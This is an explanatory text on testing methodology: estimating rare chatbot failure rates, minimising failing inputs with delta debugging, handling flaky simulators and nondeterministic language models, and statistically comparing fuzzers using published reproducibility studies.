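The Good-Turing estimate also works for a chatbot, if the tester draws questions independently from those that users ask. If 1,000 answers include three kinds of failure that occurred once each, the next question has about a 0.3% chance of revealing a new kind. Sampling becomes impractical for much rarer failures, because a million answers at two seconds each take 23 days.

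With a language model, a tester can calculate the chance of a specific answer without waiting for it to appear, because the model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. Suppose a harmful answer consists of two pieces, with probabilities of 0.001 and then 0.02. The chance of that answer is 0.00002, so it would take 50,000 answers on average to see it once. The calculation requires access to the model's probabilities and covers only that exact wording, so a harmful answer with a thousand possible wordings needs a thousand calculations.

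Averaging these probabilities over many questions estimates how often users would see the answer, but the average can depend on a few unusual questions. If one question in 10,000 produces the answer half the time and the others never do, the true rate is 5 in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 questions has a 90% chance of including none of the questions that produce the answer, in which case the estimated rate would be zero.

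Testers can reduce this risk by sampling questions that seem likely to cause failures more often, then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose 1% of users' questions ask for computer code, and the tester makes them half of a sample of 1,000. If 10 of the 500 code questions cause a failure and none of the others do, the failure rate among code questions is 2%. Code questions are 1% of what users ask, so the estimated overall rate is 1% of 2%, or 2 in 10,000. An ordinary sample of 1,000 would probably have contained no failures.

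The correction works because the tester fixed the proportions in advance. It also depends on the tester suspecting the right questions, because even if 500 ordinary questions produce no failures, the failure rate among the other 99% of questions could still be up to about 0.6%.

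## Which results can be reproduced

A tester who reports a failure may be claiming that the saved input makes the target fail, that the same search would find it again, or that the search works better than another method. Each claim can be true while the others are false. For example, a file may crash a program every time even though the fuzzer that produced it would never produce it again.

### Saved inputs and how to shrink them

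If the target is deterministic, the tester only has to save the failing input. A developer can then reproduce the failure without the search tool or its random seed, as long as the program's version, settings and environment (such as available memory) are the same.

After hundreds of mutations, most of a saved input may have nothing to do with the crash. Delta debugging, which Zeller and Hildebrandt introduced, removes the irrelevant parts. It cuts the input into pieces, then runs the target on each piece alone and on the input with each piece removed. If a smaller input still causes the failure, it repeats the process on that input. If none does, it cuts the input into smaller pieces.

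Suppose a parser crashes on `ab<cd>ef` because it can't handle a `<` followed later by a `>`. These are the main steps:

| Change | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| keep the first half | `ab<c` | no crash |
| keep the second half | `d>ef` | no crash |
| remove `ab` | `<cd>ef` | crash |
| remove `d>` instead of `ef` | `<cef` | no crash |
| remove `ef` | `<cd>` | crash |
| remove `c` | `<d>` | crash |
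| remove `d` | `<>` | crash |

The result is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single character stops the crash. A shorter failing input may still exist. If the parser first rejected any text with an unmatched round bracket, `(<>)` would be 1-minimal too, although `<>` also crashes. Removing one round bracket prevents the crash, and the method never tries removing both.

Delta debugging is a search whose only operator is deletion. Its oracle has to check for the original failure, because a deletion can stop one bug and trigger another. A tester can also apply it to an operator sequence by replaying the sequence with some operators left out. This helps most with evolved inputs, since sequences from a beam search are usually short already.

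### Simulators that change their verdict

Delta debugging normally runs a candidate once to decide whether it fails. In a driving simulator, running the same candidate again may give a different result. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) describes a scene in which the car avoided a bicycle on one run and hit it on another. Small differences in rounding and in the timing of the simulator's threads can grow until the car takes a different path.

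They ran randomly generated tests several times each on five combinations of simulator and driving system, and defined two kinds of flakiness:

```
soft flakiness = highest score − lowest score
hard flakiness = some runs pass and others fail
```

For example, suppose the score is the closest distance to the bicycle and zero is a failure. A test that scores 3.0, 2.1 and 2.6 metres over three runs has a soft flakiness of 0.9 metres but passes every time. One that scores 1.2, 0.4 and 0 metres is also hard flaky, because it passes twice and fails once.

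Between 1% and 74% of the tests were hard flaky, depending on the setup and the requirement they checked, and between 4% and 68% had notable variation in their scores. The setup that checked only whether the car kept to its lane was the most stable. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports a rate of 1% to 5%. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the scenarios in CARLA, a widely used simulator, were potentially flaky. These rates vary so much that testers need to measure flakiness in their own setup.

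One response is to discard flaky tests, as the 2022 study did. But if a car hits a bicycle in one run out of five, the cause may be a real weakness in the car or a fault in the simulator. In another of Amini and colleagues' examples, a car that had driven normally veered off the road on the fifth run, entered a parking lot and crashed into a building.

Rerunning tests also changes how many failures a search reports. Amini and colleagues compared random testing that ran each test once with a version that ran each test several times and kept the worst score. The second version found between 12 and 888 more failures, so failure counts from two studies are comparable only if both reran tests equally often. The second version also used more simulations, so the comparison doesn't show that rerunning old tests is better than trying new ones.

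*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes searching for tests that fail in several simulators with similar scores. Such a failure is less likely to come from a fault in one simulator. But the search may drop a real failure that only one simulator models accurately.

### Language models at temperature zero

A language model's answers usually vary because the server draws each piece of text at random from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the server favours likely pieces. At temperature zero, the server picks the most likely piece, so the same question should always get the same answer.

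In practice it may not, because computers round the results of their sums, and the order of addition affects the rounding:

```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3  =  0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)  =  0.6
```

A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. This has a tiny effect on the results, but it can change which of two almost equally probable words the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then change completely. A test result can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at the time.

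Longer answers are more likely to change between runs. If each piece of text had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, an answer of 1,000 pieces would change about 10% of the time.

Testers who run the model themselves can keep the hardware, software version and batch size constant. Those who use a commercial service usually can't, and the provider may replace the model without changing its name. An agent that searches the web also depends on pages that change. In these cases the tester should save the complete record of each run, including any pages the agent read, so that others can at least check the verdict.

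### From a failure to a failure rate

When a target varies, the useful result is how often an input fails. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the true failure rate:

| Failures | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 run | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 8 in 10 runs | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| 24 in 30 runs | 80% | 61% to 92% |
| 80 in 100 runs | 80% | 71% to 87% |

The interval excludes any rate that would give less than a 2.5% chance of a result at least as high as the one observed, or less than a 2.5% chance of one at least as low. When only one failure is observed, the interval still includes a wide range of rates.

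The run that discovered the failure shouldn't count toward the input's failure rate, since the search saved the input only because that run failed. Suppose a search tries 1,000 inputs and its operators have no effect on the failure rate, so every input fails 1% of the time, just as the starting input does. The search will still save about ten "failures", each of which will pass about 99% of its reruns.

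To show that an operator caused a failure, the tester has to rerun both the starting input and the altered one. Suppose the starting input fails in 2 runs out of 10 and the altered input fails in 8 out of 10. If their true failure rates were equal, a difference at least this large would have a 2.3% chance of occurring under Fisher's exact test. With 1 failure in 5 against 4 in 5, the observed rates are still 20% and 80%, but the chance is 21%, so five runs of each input are too few.

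Checking a repair also takes repeated runs. If an input failed 10% of the time before a repair, it has a 35% chance of passing ten times in a row even if the repair did nothing. The tester needs 29 passing runs in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) applies the same reasoning to minimisation. Its first method runs each shortened input 30 times and accepts it if it fails in a similar way to the original and about as often or more often. The paper tests this method on a small robot that follows a track in a simulator and on software that assigns elevators to passengers. The elevator software uses a genetic algorithm, so its decisions vary even though its simulator is deterministic.

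One day of elevator traffic takes about four to six minutes to simulate, so 30 full-length runs take two to three hours. A faster method runs each candidate once and accepts the candidate if its failure looks like the original ones. It makes 30 runs only if that run doesn't reproduce the failure, and goes back to an earlier version if necessary. The faster method had a lower median time in all nine scenarios, although the difference was statistically significant in only three.

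The shortened inputs also reproduced the original failure more often than the full ones. On two of the robot's three tracks, the faster method's inputs had a median reproduction rate of 100%. Valle and colleagues suggest that in a long run, random variation has more time to push the system onto a different path. That is plausible, but part of the gain may come from how the inputs were selected, because both methods are more likely to accept a candidate that fails reliably.

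### Repeating the whole search

A tester may want to repeat a search to check a published result or to see whether a change to the search tool broke it. How easily this works depends on the method:

| Method | When it repeats exactly | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Random generation | same generator and random seed | random seed and the number of each run |
| Beam search | same scores and same rule for ties | operator order, tie rule, scores and the beam after each round |
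| Evolutionary search | same random seed and scores, with results processed in a fixed order | random seed, parents, scores and members of each generation |
| Coverage-guided fuzzing | same random seed, with no decision that depends on timing | starting inputs, random seed, and the time and parent of each corpus entry |

All four logs should also include the versions of the target and the search tool, their settings, and the budget. A budget in executions is easier to repeat than one in minutes, because a faster computer completes more executions in the same time.

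Of the four methods, only random generation doesn't use results from earlier runs, so the same random seed produces the same inputs in the same order even if the target is flaky. With the other three, one changed result can change the rest of the search.

Beam search makes no random choices except inside operators such as "add noise", but small changes in the scores can alter which candidates it keeps. Suppose a beam of width 5 keeps the candidates with the lowest classifier confidence, and the fifth and sixth score 0.930 and 0.931. A change of 0.002 in either score on the next run could reverse their order, and every later round would then start from different inputs.

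Flaky scores cause a different problem in evolutionary search. If the algorithm always keeps its best member, one that scored unusually well by luck can stay in the population for the rest of the search. Rerunning the best members before keeping them reduces the problem but uses more executions.

A parallel evolutionary search can be repeated exactly if it waits for each generation to finish and then processes the results in a fixed order. If it breeds a new input whenever a machine becomes free, its history depends on which machine finishes first. Parallel coverage-guided fuzzers are also hard to repeat, because they copy inputs from one another at times that depend on the computer's workload. Even a single AFL process decides which inputs to favour partly by how long each input takes to run, which can vary between runs. For these fuzzers, saving the corpus and its history is more practical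 than trying to recreate the run.

Repeating a search exactly doesn't make it more likely to succeed. In the earlier example, a beam search of width 3 dropped "darken" because it ranked fifth. The same search would miss it on every run, and the consistent results might look like reliability. The tester would learn more from a wider beam or a different starting input.

Fixing a single random seed carries the same risk. In the two-byte program where an early input can block a better one, 61% of coverage-guided runs never find the crash. A tester who always uses a seed from one of those runs will always miss it. With five independent seeds, the chance that at least one run finds a useful first input is about 92%.

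### Claims that one fuzzer beats another

Because fuzzers make random choices, one run of each is weak evidence of which is better. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 papers published between 2012 and 2018 and found problems in every evaluation. Seventeen didn't mention the number of runs, and Klees and colleagues inferred that each had used one. Of the 15 that reported several runs, 12 didn't report how much the results varied.

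"Evaluating Fuzz Testing" compared AFL with AFLFast, which modifies AFL's power schedule, generally using at least 30 runs of 24 hours. On `nm`, a program that lists the names in a compiled file, one run of AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one run of AFLFast found about 800. Over 30 runs, the medians were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast, so someone who compared only those two runs would have wrongly concluded that AFL finds more crashing inputs.

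The starting inputs made as much difference as the choice of fuzzer. The table gives the median number of crashes after 24 hours, including for AFL with its coverage guidance turned off. FFmpeg is a video-processing program.

| Target and starting input | AFL without coverage | AFL | AFLFast |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg, empty file | 0 | 382.5 | 369.5 |
| FFmpeg, generated video | 5,000 | 102 | 129 |
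| `nm`, empty file | not given | 448 | 1,239 |
| `nm`, small compiled program | not given | 23 | 24 |

AFLFast had a large lead on `nm` when fuzzing started from an empty file, but no lead when it started from a valid one. On FFmpeg, the starting input determined whether coverage guidance increased the number of crashes found. These counts include every crash that AFL classed as distinct, which greatly overstates the number of bugs, so blind fuzzing's count of 5,000 may not mean that it found more bugs.

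Running the fuzzers for longer can also reverse a result. With three real files as starting inputs for `nm`, AFLFast led by 4 crashes to 0 after six hours, but AFL led by 14 to 8 after 24 hours. Both differences were statistically significant. Klees and colleagues recommend runs of at least 24 hours and plots of the results over time.

### What happened when others re-ran the tools

Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) checked in *SoK* whether later work had followed this advice. They found 289 fuzzing papers from seven leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, chose 150 at random and read how each had evaluated its method.

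| Problem | Share of the 150 papers |
|---|---|
| Did not disclose which starting inputs they used | 50% |
| Used fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment | 55% |
| Used no statistical test | 63% |
| Gave no measure of uncertainty | 73% |

Publishing the code is more common, and 74% of all 289 papers had done so. But without the starting inputs, someone with the code may still get a different result, as the figures for `nm` show.

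They also tried to reproduce parts of eight papers and couldn't fully confirm the claims of any. One lacked essential code, so they could examine only the paper and its bug reports. They picked the eight because something in the evaluation had caught their attention, so the outcome doesn't show what share of all fuzzing papers would fail the same check.

One of the eight was the study of DARWIN, which uses evolution to choose mutation operators. In the original experiments, DARWIN had the highest median coverage on 15 of 19 programs. In the new ones, it was clearly ahead on 4 of 18. MOPT did much worse than AFL in the original experiments but not in the new ones, probably because the original study used a version of MOPT that could use only some of its operators. The original comparison is therefore poor evidence against MOPT.

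Schloegel and colleagues then replaced DARWIN's evolutionary choice of operators with random changes at regular intervals, and coverage did not differ significantly. DARWIN may still be a good fuzzer, but this experiment provides no evidence that evolution improves its coverage.

The other cases had a variety of causes:

- FuzzJIT, which tests JavaScript engines, had a published lead of 16% to 33% in coverage over an earlier tool, Fuzzilli. In the re-run, it covered 2% to 12% less. The original comparison may have used an outdated version of Fuzzilli.
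- MemLock, which looks for excessive memory use, found many more crashes than AFL that AFL classed as distinct. On three programs, these came from three bugs, while AFL had found four.
- FishFuzz covered 8.44% more of one program than AFL++ when the measurement included extra code that only FishFuzz had used as guidance. Without that code, its lead was 1.69%.
- PolyFuzz's published files gave it a better set of starting inputs than its rival on one target. PolyFuzz covered 814 edges with its own set before fuzzing began, and 218 with its rival's.

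FuzzJIT and MemLock had both passed reviews of their published code. Those reviews checked that the tools were usable, which is easier than checking that the results can be reproduced. The last two cases also broke the rule for a fair comparison.

### A small example with two fuzzers

Suppose fuzzers P and Q each run five times and cover these numbers of branches, in hundreds:

```
P:  12  15  17  18  20      average 16.4
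Q:  10  11  13  14  16      average 12.8
```

The A12 effect size is the chance that a randomly chosen run of P beats a randomly chosen run of Q, with a tie counting as half. There are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs to compare. P's run of 12 beats two of Q's runs, its run of 15 beats four, and the other three beat all five:

```
A12 = (2 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 25 = 21 / 25 = 0.84
```

An A12 of 0.5 means that neither fuzzer tends to win, so 0.84 is a large advantage. The Mann-Whitney test estimates how likely an advantage at least this large would be by chance. If the fuzzers were equally good, all 252 ways of dividing these ten results into two groups of five would be equally likely. In 24 of them, one group wins at least 21 of the 25 pairs, so the p-value is 24/252, or about 0.095. This is above the usual limit of 0.05, so the tester should make more runs before claiming that P is better. If ten runs of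 each fuzzer gave the same A12, the p-value would be about 0.01.

With three runs per fuzzer, the test can never give a p-value as low as 0.05. Six results can be split evenly between two fuzzers in only 20 ways, and in two of those, every result from one fuzzer is higher than every result from the other, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. Schloegel and colleagues give the example of one fuzzer that covers about 1,000 branches in each of three runs and another that covers about 1,200. The difference is obvious, but it isn't statistically significant under this test. They recommend at least ten runs, while Klees and colleagues used 30.

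A12 can be high even when the difference is too small to matter. If P always covered 1,001 branches and Q always covered 1,000, A12 would be 1. A tester should therefore report the medians as well. For a result with only two outcomes, such as whether a run found a particular bug, Fisher's exact test is the better choice.

A deterministic beam search gives the same result every time it runs from the same starting input, so 30 such runs count as one observation. The tester can instead compare the methods on many starting inputs. Suppose beam search does better than another method on 15 of 20 inputs and worse on the other 5. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

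These tests account for luck in the runs, but a comparison also depends on which programs are chosen. In *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!*, Paaßen, Surminski and colleagues (2021) ran AFL, three tools derived from it and several variants of AFL on 42 programs with one known bug each. After ten runs per program, AFL and FairFuzz clearly ranked above AFLFast, but after 30 the three were about equal. Even with 30 runs per program, some random sets of 35 of the 42 programs produced a substantially different ranking.
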